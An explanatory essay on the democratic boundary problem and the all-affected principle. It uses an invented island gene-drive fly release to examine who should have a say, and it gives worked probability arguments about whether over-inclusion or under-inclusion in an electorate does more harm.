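# Who should have a say over decisions that impose risks on non-users and future people

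## The question, the people concerned and the kinds of say

Governments, companies and expert committees regularly decide whether to build, release or restrict technologies that can harm people who will never use them. Some of those people live nearby, some live in another country, and some do not exist yet. The theory of democratic inclusion, a part of political philosophy, asks who has a right to take part in such collective decisions. A say can be anything from a veto to having somebody speak on one's behalf. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, complained in 1970 that the question of inclusion was "a problem almost totally neglected by all the great political philosophers". It did not get its usual name until 1983, when Frederick Whelan called it the boundary problem. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius calls Whelan's paper the pioneering one and finds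 very little earlier work apart from Dahl's.

### An island and a fly

In an invented case, four hundred fruit growers on an island of 30,000 people lose much of their crop every year to a small fly. A laboratory has bred an altered fly that passes its alteration to nearly all of its offspring, whereas an ordinary gene passes to about half. Females that inherit the alteration from both parents are sterile. If a few thousand of these flies are released, the alteration will spread through the wild population over some years, and then the population will collapse. The flies cannot be recalled once released. A release board of nine members, all appointed by the island's government, must decide whether to allow the release. This board is a stakeholder body, meaning a board, panel, council or assembly that decides or advises on a technology and whose members should represent the people concerned.

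The growers are the users. They asked for the fly and will pay for it. Everyone else it affects is a non-user, a person who bears the effects of a technology without using it or agreeing to it. Some non-users are among the other 29,600 islanders. Many of them would gain, because the growers' insecticide now drifts into their gardens and wells, but a few, who gather and sell wild herbs that the fly pollinates, would lose. Other non-users live on the mainland, a separate country thirty kilometres across a strait, with two million people along its coast. The wind may well carry the flies there. Mainland orchards would then do better, but mainland onion-seed farmers, who rely on the fly for pollination, could lose their living.

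The decision also affects future people, who do not yet exist when the board votes. They will inherit an island, and perhaps a continent, without the fly, along with any mistake the board has made. Nobody could list them all, because they are an unbounded population, a group with no natural limit in space or time. The distant non-users are nearly unbounded too, since flies also travel in fruit crates.

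If the decision were left to the market, the growers and the laboratory would make it by striking a bargain. A seed farmer across the strait could in principle pay the growers to hold off, if she heard of the plan in time, found the other seed farmers and agreed a price with four hundred people. A person born in sixty years can offer the growers nothing. Even people who are able to bargain may do badly. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) reports an argument by the philosopher Thomas Christiano that the party with more at stake usually has less bargaining power, because having much at stake partly means having poor alternatives.

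An ordinary national vote would include the herb gatherers but still leave out the mainland. Arrhenius imagines that the United States government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and holds a referendum on where to conduct them. Over the Nevada desert, the fallout would reach only Americans; next to the Mexican border, the wind would carry it only to Mexicans. American voters choose the border by a large majority, and if the existing state is the right electorate, then the right people voted. Arrhenius also gives a real case, the Barsebäck nuclear plant on the south coast of Sweden. The Swedish parliament controlled where the plant went and how it ran, yet the whole of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of it. Arrhenius concedes that Danes could lobby Swedes, but they had hardly any other influence. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*,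 writes that people in one country can experience another country's democratic decisions as tyranny. Redrawing borders would not help future people, though. Even a referendum of everyone alive would leave them out because they are, as Arrhenius says, "simply not around".

### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Suppose the island's government offers to hold a referendum in response to complaints from the coast. Someone must first decide who can vote. The release may well pass if only islanders vote, but if the coast votes too, its two million people will far outnumber the island's thirty thousand. Holding an earlier vote on who is eligible doesn't solve the problem, because someone must also decide who can take part in that vote. Islanders voting alone would probably keep the decision among islanders, and a joint electorate would probably keep the vote joint. A further vote to choose between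 the two electorates would raise the same difficulty, as would any vote held to settle that one.

The boundary problem is the question of who is entitled to take part in a collective decision. A vote can't settle it unless someone has already decided who votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that letting the people decide their own boundaries may work in practice, but that it begs the question of who the people are. Whelan concluded that the boundary is "one matter of collective decision that cannot be decided democratically". Song (2012) quotes this line in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* in order to dispute it. In an essay in Bowman's collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), the political theorist Robert Goodin notes that Whelan also accepted an awkward consequence, which is that however fair the voting inside a community, its results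 depend partly on earlier, undemocratic decisions about who belonged to it.

Real disputes arise over who should get a vote. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic approved the Good Friday Agreement in referendums, while people in Great Britain had no vote and only their government represented them. Arrhenius observes that an old-style unionist would have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or Northern Ireland alone, and that an Irish nationalist would have called either electorate a gerrymander; both could be sincere democrats. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only residents of the city could vote, and many people thought that commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too.

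One response, from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is that every people must define itself. He held that an outsider may dislike a society that bars women or dissenters from voting but has no ground for calling it undemocratic. Dahl replied that on this view Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and that the American South was surely undemocratic towards the black people it excluded. Song and Arrhenius argue that the regress defeats only the idea that democracy is just a voting procedure. If voting serves some deeper value, one can ask what that value implies about who should vote, and answering doesn't require a prior ballot. Song starts from political equality and the solidarity that sustains it, and concludes that the proper electorate is the territorial state, while Arrhenius starts from a fair distribution of power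 and concludes that it is the people whom the decision affects.

### What touches all

Arrhenius's answer is a version of the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Many, perhaps most, contemporary writers on the boundary problem accept some form of it. Dahl wrote in 1970 that "everyone who is affected by the decisions of a government should have the right ..." His wording covers only governments, but Fung and Gray note that later authors have extended the principle to companies, charities and even private individuals.

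The idea has a Roman precursor, known as *quod omnes tangit* ("what touches all"). Lane, in *The All-Affected Principle and Climate Change*, traces it to a law of the emperor Justinian from 531. When several guardians shared the care of one ward, all of them had to consent before anyone could bring proceedings to end the joint guardianship. According to an essay that Liberty Fund (2015) published on medieval legal texts, lawyers of the period used the maxim to justify the power of representatives in early parliaments to bind the people they represented, though the original law "said nothing of the sort". The Roman case was much easier than the island's. The guardians were few and known by name, and the law dealt with something that affected them all in the same way, whereas a fruit grower and a seed farmer stand to be affected in opposite ways. The rule also did not require the consent of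 the ward, for whose sake the guardianship existed.

Dahl called the principle "very likely the best general principle of inclusion that you are likely to find", but almost immediately raised doubts about it. He asked whether each decision should have its own electorate, since three residents of one city might have quite different interests in its schools and its zoning. He also asked whether people who pay more tax should have more voice, since tax decisions affect them more. Later writers most often quote his example of a friend in Latin America, who had said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections because of what those elections do to his country. Dahl told his readers not to dismiss the remark as absurd. Goodin reads Dahl as troubled by the principle's implications but unable to fault its logic.

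Fung and Gray write that giving a vote to everyone affected by American policy would add billions of people to the electorate and dilute citizens' votes, but that many foreigners harmed by that policy have good cause for complaint. They suggest that what Dahl found absurd may be a merit of the principle, now that so much harm crosses borders. They open with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texas billionaire fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This improves the climate in some countries but brings worse storms to others, whose governments have no peaceful way to object and send spies and soldiers instead. Who gets a say under the principle depends on what counts as being affected, and Goodin includes everyone whom a decision might possibly affect.

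### Kinds of say

Dahl's friend spoke of voting, but people can influence a decision in other ways, and much of the disagreement over who should be included is about which kinds of influence they should have. The table lists these kinds roughly from strongest to weakest. A stake, in the third row, is how much better or worse a person fares under one option than under another, allowing for probability.

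| Kind of say | What it gives the holder | On the release board |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Power to block the decision alone | One herb gatherer refuses, and the flies stay in the laboratory |
| Equal vote | The same weight as every other voter | A seed farmer casts one vote among some two million |
| Weighted vote | More or less weight, according to stake | Her vote counts for more than that of a mainland clerk who would hardly notice the change |
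| Hearing | A right to speak to the deciders before they decide | She gives evidence, and the board may then vote as it likes |
| Representation by a proxy | A living person who speaks or votes for someone who cannot | One board member acts for islanders not yet born |
| Duty on deciders to consider you | No active part | The board must study the effect on mainland crops before it votes |

The order is only approximate. A weighted vote is worth more than an equal one to a person with a great deal to lose. A proxy with a vote on the board has more power than any witness who appears before it, though the unborn islander has no control over how the proxy uses that power. Fung and Gray think influence in proportion to stake is the more natural reading of the all-affected principle, though harder to put into practice, and they see rough approximations of it in ordinary life. For example, a school's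 parent-teacher association is normally open to its parents and teachers, not to the whole neighbourhood.

The table leaves out bargaining between governments. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of acid rain that forms over the United States and falls on Canada. If Canada can negotiate fairly and effectively for less pollution or for compensation, Canadians arguably have their say without voting in American elections. On that reading, the all-affected principle would not require any change in who votes. The mainland government might likewise bargain with the island over the fly, though the mainland's seed farmers would then depend on how much importance their own ministers gave to onions.

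One could also dispute whether the bottom row of the table is a say at all. Fung and Gray count a legal duty to review effects as a passive form of influence, weaker than a vote but still worth having. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, distinguishes between who decides, how they should go about deciding, and what the decision should be. A duty to weigh other people's interests concerns how the deciders reach a decision and gives nobody else a share in making it. She doubts that everyone a decision affects ought to take part in making it, but finds it plausible that those who do decide should usually take everyone's interests into account.

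Theorists' wordings show how easily the two questions are confused. Arrhenius collects several versions of the all-affected principle. Whelan's gives those affected "a voice", another philosopher's gives them a vote, a third's lets them take part, and a fourth makes their power proportional to their stakes. Two members of the release board could both endorse the principle and still disagree about the mainland, because one has a public hearing in mind and the other a ballot of two million people.

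### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule for deciding who gets a say can be over-inclusive, giving a say to people who have no claim to one, or under-inclusive, denying a say to people who do. Song gives citizenship as an example of a rule that is both by the all-affected standard, because it gives a say to expatriates whom a state's policies no longer affect and denies one to resident foreigners who live under those policies every day.

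A man who left the island forty years ago lives on another continent and has no property or relatives on the island. He is still on the electoral roll and will get a postal ballot if the board calls a referendum, which makes him a case of over-inclusion. Jennifer Rubenstein, whose work Fung and Gray summarise, calls the demand to keep such people out the "exclusive face" of the all-affected principle: those whom a decision does not affect should have no influence over it. The mainland seed farmer is a case of under-inclusion if her crop will fail without the fly and she has no ballot, no hearing and nobody on the board to speak for her. The man's vote slightly reduces every other voter's influence, whereas the farmer's exclusion removes all the influence she might have had over her own livelihood.

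Both labels presuppose a test of who has a claim, and different tests give different answers. Under the all-subjected principle, only the people whom a decision binds should have a say in it, so the seed farmer may have no claim, since the board's ruling binds nobody on the mainland. The board must also draw up its register without knowing whether the fly will ever cross the strait. It could send ballots to two million people on the coast who turn out to have nothing at stake because the fly stays on the island, or send none and shut out the farmers with the most to lose if the wind carries the fly across.

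## What counts as being affected by a decision

Anyone who draws up a voting register under the all-affected principle must first define "affected". Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, favours the principle but argues that the obvious definition, the people whose lives the decision actually changes, is incoherent. He sees some sense in basing electorates on nationality, as most are, because people who share a territory and a history usually feel the effects of what their neighbours do. But then their linked interests justify the electorate, and interests can also be linked across a border. For example, a national fishing quota binds only that country's fishermen but affects foreign ones too.

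### The circle

Suppose that 16,000 islanders want the fly released and 9,000 do not, that all 10,000 onion-seed farmers on the mainland oppose the release, and that the wind is certain to carry the fly across. Leaving other mainlanders aside for now, if only islanders vote, the release passes by 16,000 to 9,000 and the seed crop fails. The decision has then affected the farmers, so they should have had votes. But if they do have votes, the release loses by 19,000 to 16,000, the fly stays in the laboratory and nothing changes on the mainland. The decision has then affected none of the farmers, so none of them should have voted. Whichever electorate the board picks, the result implies that it should have picked the other.

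Goodin objects that whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes, so nobody can settle who votes by first finding out whom the decision affects. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (*Res Cogitans*, 2015), Lagerspetz gives a version with only two people, A and B. One option would change only A's situation, and the other only B's. If only actual effects count, A alone was entitled to decide if the first option wins, and B alone if the second does. Most people would think that both had a claim to a say all along.

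The circle is a separate problem from the endless series of votes on who may vote. *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson, 2021) argues that the series is harmless, because a decision can be democratic without being democratic "all the way down". It imagines a monarch who, just before an unavoidable resignation, lays down fair rules of debate and voting that the people would have rejected in a ballot. If the people later vote unanimously under those rules, their decision still seems democratic. By the same reasoning, the island's government could tell an official to compile the register without a vote. But she would still face Goodin's circle, because there would be no correct list for her to find.

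Arrhenius answers a version of the problem posed by the political philosopher David Miller, in which group X must choose between two policies and only one of them harms group Y. In Arrhenius's figures, the first policy gives X 10 and Y −10, and the second gives X 5 and Y 0. Miller measures effects against the existing situation, so Y is affected only if the first policy wins. Arrhenius instead compares the two outcomes with each other. Y does ten units better under the second policy than under the first, so Y counts as affected before anyone votes and however the vote turns out. By the same test, the seed farmers belong on the register even if their own votes keep the fly in the laboratory, because they have a crop if it stays there and none if it gets out. David Owen's *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) also defends the actual-effects reading against Goodin's charge.

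Arrhenius's reply breaks the circle as long as the list of options is fixed, but someone has to choose those options. Suppose the island's government alone decides on a release and asks the board only whether to use the north shore or the south shore. If the fly would reach the mainland from either, the seed farmers do equally badly under both options. They therefore have nothing at stake in the vote and drop off the register, although they are about to lose their livelihood. Arrhenius counts control of the agenda as a kind of influence, so he could answer that choosing the options was itself a decision in which the farmers had a great deal at stake. That seems right, but it leads directly to Goodin's next step.

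### Probable and possible effects

One could instead include everyone the decision will probably affect. Biologists can estimate how likely a released fly is to cross the strait without knowing who votes, but the chance that the board will release the fly depends on who votes. If only islanders vote, a release is almost certain and will probably affect the seed farmers, so the farmers should vote too. But if the farmers can vote, a release is unlikely, so they will probably not be affected and should not vote. The test is still circular, because who should vote depends on the likely decision, which depends on who votes. Avoiding this requires asking what would happen to people under each option the board could choose, including those it is unlikely to choose.

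Goodin counts a person as affected if any possible outcome of the decision would change their position from what it is now. The seed farmers clearly qualify. But the possible outcomes depend on which proposals reach the board, so he also asks who should control the agenda, which could include almost anything. The island might spend the money for the release on a harbour instead, or on medicine for children in another hemisphere. Lagerspetz makes the same point about a single dollar or an hour of someone's time. Either could always have been used for something else, so everyone in the world has a possible interest in every decision.

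Goodin accepts this conclusion. He writes that the principle, read this way, means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He admits that nobody could run such a system, and he thinks private life and the internal business of firms need protection from the votes of everyone they might affect. In his view, a consistent electorate would have power either over everything or only over matters in which its members have a direct interest.

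Arrhenius argues that a test for who is affected need not be circular or include everyone in the world. He would include people who have something at stake in the choice between the options actually being considered, and leave out those who would have a stake only in a different choice. If probabilities also count, a person's influence should be smaller the less likely the decision is to affect her, which leaves most people with little or no influence over most decisions.

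*The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) limits the options in another way, by including in a state's electorate everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Applied to the release board, this rule prevents the trick with the two shores. The board has the authority to refuse a release altogether, so the seed farmers belong on the register whatever question is on the ballot paper. It also excludes the harbour and the medicine, because a board that can only license flies can't pay for either. It would limit a national government's electorate less, because such a government can lawfully do many more things. The rule also leaves out people harmed in ways nobody could foresee, and those could be the worst harms from a new organism.

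Lagerspetz argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one but that it defeats the purpose of the principle. People adopted the principle to decide where to draw boundaries between electorates. If the ideal has no boundaries, it doesn't help with drawing the second-best ones that any real institution needs. If the whole world can't vote about the fly, it doesn't follow that the island and the mainland should vote together rather than the island alone, since whatever rules out a worldwide vote may also rule out a joint one.

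Arrhenius compares the all-affected principle to utilitarianism, an ideal that people can pursue through rules of thumb without calculating the effects of every act. Lagerspetz replies that utilitarians have a single quantity to maximise, so they can at least say which rule comes closer to the ideal. The all-affected principle is only one requirement among many and has no such measure. This is a serious objection to Goodin's reading, but the claim that no other reading is coherent goes too far. Lagerspetz moves from a choice in which A and B both have something at stake to an electorate of all humanity, while Arrhenius's test would stop at A and B.

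### Compensation in place of votes

Since a worldwide electorate isn't feasible, Goodin proposes relying on international law instead. Under laws agreed worldwide, people would receive compensation when a foreign decision damages their interests. The islanders could then vote alone, but they would have to pay the seed farmers for the lost crop. That cost might change some islanders' votes.

Saunders, in *Defining the demos*, also prefers to protect outsiders without giving them votes, though he rejects the all-affected principle. Democracy, in his view, is about people acting together, so what a group may do matters more than who is affected by it. An individual may ordinarily run her own life as long as she doesn't injure others, and a group can be held to a similar limit. On this view, the seed farmers need a rule, rather than a vote, to keep the island from destroying their livelihood.

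Either arrangement could serve a seed farmer well if she can show what she used to earn and that the fly caused her loss. Both would protect her much less if money couldn't make up for the loss, or if the loss was more than a small island could ever pay. Someone must also decide what counts as an injury and how much it is worth. If those rules need worldwide agreement, as Goodin's do, someone must again decide who takes part in writing them.

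### Nearness and repeated dealings

Goodin (2024) returns to the subject in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, asking what could ever have justified electorates based on territory. People who live close together tend to deal with one another more often, on more matters, more deeply and with more certainty. People whose actions affect one another in this way can all gain by making some decisions jointly. If the same situations keep recurring, standing rules also take less effort than striking a new bargain each time. Goodin compares this with the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm, which explains why a business may hire staff rather than buy each piece of work on the market.

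In a country cut off from the rest of the world, the people living in its territory would be the right electorate. Goodin suggests Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival as an approximate example, though he adds that its isolation probably affected foreigners too. States now regularly affect distant people by waging war or dumping farm surpluses abroad. Goodin argues that nearness mattered only because it indicated frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings, and that it no longer indicates them well. People who have such dealings with foreigners have as much reason to vote together with them as with their neighbours. He proposes a higher tier of government with power only over matters that cross borders, leaving local matters to local voters.

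The seed farmer does badly on this test. She may never have had any dealings with the island. The release would happen once and concern a single matter, and the fly might never reach her. Only the depth of the effect, if it came, would count in her favour. Goodin acknowledges that one unlikely dealing on a narrow matter, such as with an oncologist, can be much more important than others that are frequent and certain. He says that there is almost certainly no "bright line" for how much of each feature is enough, and he leaves open how far strength on one can make up for weakness on another. Whether his test includes the seed farmer depends on that trade-off.

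Suppose the farmer visits a mainland shop 200 times a year and each visit is worth one unit to her. The fly has a one in fifty chance of crossing the strait, and if it does, she loses 50,000 units. Her expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is 1,000 units, five times what the shop is worth to her in a year. Yet her dealings with the shopkeeper are far more frequent and certain. Goodin values the four features because dealings that have them usually have more important consequences. The features are then only signs of importance, and they mislead, as nearness does, when a rare disaster outweighs everyday business. A test based directly on consequences would include the farmer among those affected.

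Goodin's proposed tier of government would handle such cases better than the test does. A body responsible for many kinds of cross-border effects would regularly deal with dangerous projects, even if each project threatened different people and did so only once. Goodin also describes its purpose broadly, as preventing states from affecting outsiders without giving them a proper say. The efficiency argument helps the seed farmer less. It supports standing rules because the same situations recur, so it gives little reason to set up a joint electorate for a single fly release.

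### Thresholds and essential interests

Many defenders of the principle try to limit it by ignoring trivial effects. Lagerspetz thinks the version that best captures its supporters' intuitions gives competent adults a claim if a decision is likely to affect their interests "in a significant way". Arrhenius remarks that the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is no business of Icelanders, but that the hair spray used by Waco's teachers might be if it destroys the ozone layer. But one teacher's can of hair spray has practically no effect on any Icelander, and the damage becomes serious only when millions of people use it. A threshold applied to each decision separately would miss this damage, so it would have to apply to a whole policy or practice, such as allowing the spray to be sold.

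Unlikely disasters create a further difficulty, because "significant" might refer to the size of the possible loss or to the expected loss, which is that size multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of ruin is significant by size but may not be by expected loss. If size alone counts, nearly everyone is included again, since almost any decision could conceivably ruin somebody. If expected loss counts, the register depends on an estimate that experts may dispute, such as the chance that a few flies survive a thirty-kilometre crossing. Lagerspetz points out that significance is also partly relative. A loss of money that would matter in most settings looks small when other people's lives are at stake.

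A threshold also can't depend on how strongly people feel. Someone's disgust at a neighbour's reading or sex life may seriously damage her well-being, but Arrhenius denies that this entitles her to any power over the neighbour. The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar case against the whole principle. In his example, four men propose to a woman, and her choice will matter greatly to all of them, but that doesn't entitle them to vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius answers that the principle can give her a veto, while the suitors may still try to win her over with flowers and poems.

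Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, counts only effects on essential interests, which he defines as interests in self-development and self-determination. Self-development means developing the capabilities people need to realise their potential, and self-determination means governing one's own life and sharing in decisions with others. Food, shelter, education and security matter for these, but failing to get a seat at a new film does not. The suitors have no right to decide because that would override the woman's self-determination. Warren thinks Goodin reaches his extreme conclusion only by assuming that every effect gives people an equal entitlement, and in particular a vote. In Warren's view, people's claims grow stronger the more a decision affects their essential interests, and they can also press those claims through protest, lawsuits or advocacy groups.

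Warren's limit would include the seed farmer and the herb gatherer, whose livelihoods are in danger, and exclude a mainland clerk who would barely notice the change. But it doesn't restrict which options count. The money spent on the release could still have paid for medicine, and the people whom the medicine would have saved clearly have an essential interest. To stop the group from expanding in this way, Warren's limit needs to be combined with something like Hultin Rosenberg's. The board would then include the people whose livelihood, health or security would foreseeably depend on whether it allowed the release. The board could try to apply this test, though the group might still be very large, and it would be larger still if a decision can affect people who are not yet born.

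Gray (2024) writes in *Two Complaints about Undemocratic Exclusion* that to demand democratic inclusion is to demand "not to be under the arbitrary and one-sided power of others". Fung and Gray explain that his account concerns the relationships that make harmful decisions possible, and protects people's vital interests in not being dominated and in not having their own judgement usurped. On this view, the seed farmers have a complaint as soon as the island can release the fly without consulting them, even if it never does. This avoids the circularity, because the relationship exists before anybody votes. But a laboratory whose fly could spread across a continent has one-sided power over everyone who lives there, so for a technology that spreads by itself, Gray's test could include nearly as many people as Goodin's.

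Lagerspetz defends a weaker principle, that people significantly affected by a decision normally have a right to be heard. They may be entitled to information and consultation, for example, or to complain, appeal or sue. Equal votes need further justification, which he finds in citizenship of a modern state. He also doubts that interests can be a starting point independent of politics, because political institutions do so much to create them. A farmer may grow onion seed, for instance, only because her government subsidises it. On his view, people on the coast would have a good claim to a hearing before the board, but not to two million votes.

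### Harm and benefit

The release would help the mainland's orchard owners, but Lagerspetz would not count that benefit as grounds for a say, since he takes it as clear that only harm can create a right to participate. Bengtson (2021) examines this assumption in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*. His "question of asymmetry" is whether only people whom a decision would harm have a claim to be included, or whether people who would benefit have one too. Goodin's asymmetry argument is a separate one, which compares the error of including too many people with that of including too few.

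Bengtson finds that many writers count people as affected only if a decision harms them. Whelan thought that the all-affected principle came from "a spirit of defensiveness", with the passive many needing some protection against burdens that others impose on them. Saunders doubted that anyone must give people a vote before benefiting them, perhaps provided that they see it as a benefit. The two main reasons given for the principle are that it lets people protect their interests and that it lets them govern themselves, and Bengtson argues that neither justifies leaving out those who benefit. An orchard owner who loses fruit to the fly every summer may need the board to approve a release as badly as the seed farmer needs it to refuse one. If the board decides without her, she has no more control over that part of her life than the seed farmer has.

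Counting only harm would also bias the result. The mainland's register would contain 10,000 seed farmers and no orchard owners, so the coast would certainly vote against the release. Whether something is a harm also depends on what one compares it with. A refusal leaves the orchard owners as well off as they are now, but with smaller harvests than they would have after a release. Arrhenius's test avoids this difficulty because it compares the options with each other and treats a missed gain like a loss. Bengtson expects his answer to make a practical difference in climate, welfare and immigration policy. If only harm counts, a government can argue that closing its border merely withholds a benefit from would-be immigrants and so gives them no claim to be included. In Bengtson's view, the benefit they stand to gain is enough to give them that claim.

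## Whether including too many is better than including too few

However the release board defines "affected", it will be unclear whether some people belong on the register. The official who compiles it may not know which farms lie downwind, or which islanders still gather herbs. She can add the doubtful names and risk over-inclusion, or leave them off and risk under-inclusion. If one error does much less damage than the other, she can risk that one without settling every case. Goodin thinks over-inclusion does no damage at all.

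### What Goodin says about the two errors

Goodin writes in his 2007 essay on enfranchising affected interests, in a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, that giving votes to people whose interests are not at issue "makes no difference to the political outcome", so the only worry is whether everyone with affected interests has been included. He repeats in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that "it is only underinclusiveness that needs worry us".

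Goodin's argument assumes that people vote purely on the basis of their interests. Someone with no interest in the result then has no reason to prefer either option and will vote at random, and random votes for the two sides offset each other. Including such people therefore does no harm, though Goodin adds that he is judging only by the consequences of the vote. In a footnote, he grants that it would be a concern if unaffected people voted in a non-random way. His example, from the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, is expatriates who can still vote in a country they have left.

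His later essay in Bowman's collection is more cautious. He writes that extra votes "might be harmless" if their holders vote randomly or not at all. He also separates the two halves of the usual formula, that "all and only" the people who pass some test should have a vote. An argument for including everyone who passes need not justify excluding everyone who fails.

Goodin's asymmetry argument can be set out as follows:

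1. People vote purely on the basis of their own interests.
2. People with nothing at stake therefore abstain or vote at random.
3. Random votes for the two options cancel out.
4. So adding people with nothing at stake does not change the result.
5. Leaving out people who have something at stake keeps their interests out of the count and can change the result.
6. So under-inclusion can do harm and over-inclusion cannot, and anyone in doubt should include.

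The claim about excluded people depends on Goodin's view that people are usually the best judges of their own interests. If they are, the surest way to get an interest counted is to give the person who has it a vote. Goodin doesn't quite say that people should be included in cases of doubt, but this follows easily, since nobody should risk a harmful error to avoid a harmless one. One could argue more weakly that including too many people is only less harmful than including too few. That argument could hold even if random votes don't quite cancel out, but making it would require some estimate of how much harm each error does.

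### A vote on one valley

Suppose traps could keep the altered fly out of one upland valley, and the laboratory would pay for them. The choice matters to exactly 100 people, who all make their living in the valley. Sixty gather herbs and want the traps, while forty grow fruit and would rather have the fly. If only these 100 people vote, the traps win by 20 votes.

The official might compile her register from a list of landowners and so miss 30 gatherers who rent. The gatherers then lose the vote 30 to 40, a reversal caused by under-inclusion rather than chance.

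Alternatively, she might list all 100 and add 100 residents of the island's port, who have nothing at stake and vote by tossing coins. On average their votes cancel out and the traps still win by 20. But each of these votes moves the margin by one, up or down with equal chance, so the standard deviation of the residents' margin, which measures its typical size, is the square root of the number of residents, here 10. The traps lose only if at least 61 of the 100 residents vote against them, which has a 1.8% chance. The chance of a tie is another 1.1%.

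If 10,000 port residents vote by coin toss, they have about a 42% chance of overturning the gatherers' 20-vote lead and defeating the traps. To do so, at least 5,011 of them must vote against. The number voting against has an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, so the threshold is (5,010.5 − 5,000) ÷ 50 = 0.21 standard deviations above the average, where the half vote corrects for approximating whole numbers with a smooth curve. As the port's electorate grows, the chance approaches 50%, the same as deciding by a single coin toss.

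Goodin is right that random votes cancel out on average. They also cancel as a share of the total, because the gap between the two sides becomes a smaller percentage as more people vote. But the gap tends to grow in number of votes, while the affected group's lead stays fixed. Lagerspetz illustrates Goodin's reasoning with 1,000 affected people and a million unaffected ones, of whom about 500,000 would vote each way. The gap between the unaffected voters' two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, as many as the affected group has altogether. Even if all 1,000 affected people voted the same way, the million random voters would defeat them about 16% of the time.

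Random voting is also the most favourable assumption. If the 10,000 port residents lean against the traps by just 51 to 49, on average 5,100 vote against and 4,900 for. Their margin of 200 exceeds the valley's lead of 20, so the gatherers lose by 180 votes on average. The table gives the chance that the gatherers lose, not counting ties as losses.

| Port residents voting | Standard deviation of their margin | Gatherers lose if the port tosses coins | Gatherers lose if the port leans 51 to 49 against them |
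|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 votes | 2% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 32 votes | 25% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 100 votes | 42% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 (imagined) | 1,000 votes | 49% | Almost 100% |

Lagerspetz gives several reasons to expect that people without a real stake will tend to vote the same way. People vote on trivial or mistaken interests, on "nosy" preferences about how others should live, and on old prejudices. A port resident might think the traps ugly, wrongly believe that her taxes pay for them, or have been brought up to look down on valley people. None of these gives her a real stake, but each could sway her vote, and many of her neighbours may think the same way.

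The comparison so far is a little unfair to exclusion because all 30 people left off the register were gatherers. If the official loses 30 of the 100 names at random, the result reverses only if at least 26 of them belong to gatherers, which happens about one time in 4,000. Random exclusion rarely changes the result, and neither do a few coin tossers. Both errors become serious when they fall mainly on one side. Exclusion usually does, because a list of landowners misses tenants and a national register misses foreigners. But the opinions of a large group of outsiders are hardly ever perfectly balanced either, so Goodin's conclusion can't rest only on the difference between adding people and leaving them out.

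### When extra voters do little harm

Extra voters don't change the result if they all abstain. If they vote, their effect depends on how many there are compared with the lead among the affected. If they vote at random, the chance that they reverse the result is about 2% or less as long as their number is no more than a quarter of the square of the lead, which is 100 voters for a lead of 20. If they lean 51 to 49 against the leading option, every hundred who vote reduce the lead by two on average, so 1,000 are enough to cancel a lead of 20 on average.

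Adding many voters can also be harmless if each extra vote has almost no weight. Suppose a port resident's vote counts for a hundredth of a gatherer's. If 10,000 residents lean 51 to 49 against the leading option, they reduce its lead by only two votes on average, and chance typically changes that by about one vote. One of the weighting rules that the political theorists Angell and Huseby discuss would have roughly this effect, because it weights each person's vote by how much the decision affects her.

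Including unaffected people is harmless only if they abstain, are few, or have votes that carry almost no weight. Goodin's ideal electorate is the whole world, so the unaffected would not be few, and in existing democracies each person has one full vote. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on unaffected people abstaining.

Most of the port's residents would probably abstain from a vote about traps in a distant valley, but any who did vote are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose a campaign against all insect trapping, run from another continent, persuades 21 of the 10,000 residents to vote against the traps while the rest abstain. The traps then lose by 61 to 60, and about a fifth of one per cent of the port's residents have overruled the people who live off the valley. Widespread abstention therefore makes it easier for organised outsiders to decide the vote. Indifferent people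 protect the affected only if all of them abstain, or if those who vote don't lean the same way.

The expatriates in Goodin's footnote pose the same danger. The man who left the island forty years ago may remember the orchards fondly and vote to save the fruit. His vote alone would hardly matter. But several thousand emigrants who left at the same time for the same reasons could easily share his sentiment, and they could decide whether the release goes ahead even though the outcome would leave none of them better or worse off.

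### Influence and self-government

A gatherer loses influence when the port joins the vote, even if the traps still win, so the chance of a wrong result doesn't capture all the damage. If everyone else votes by coin toss, her chance of breaking a tie is about 8% in an electorate of 100 and about 0.8% in one of 10,100. *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, by Warren (2017), describes the general worry that as an electorate expands, each member's say shrinks until it is "infinitesimally small" and democracy means little in practice. The ties of obligation among people who live near one another also weaken, and so does their willingness to accept a common decision.

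Warren thinks these objections are much weaker if each issue has its own decision-making body, made up of the people whose essential interests depend on the outcome. That might work for the valley, where the 100 could decide about the traps and all the islanders could decide about the release. But this deals with the complaint about large electorates by excluding unaffected people, which would be unnecessary if including them did no harm.

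People who already have the vote have often complained, for bad reasons, that new voters would dilute their power. In his essay in Bowman's collection, Goodin recalls the campaign for Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. The newspaper *Poor Man's Guardian* trusted that the people about to gain the vote would help the rest to get it. But once middle-class men could vote, they were not eager to share that power. Goodin suspects that present-day resistance to letting foreigners vote protects privilege in much the same way.

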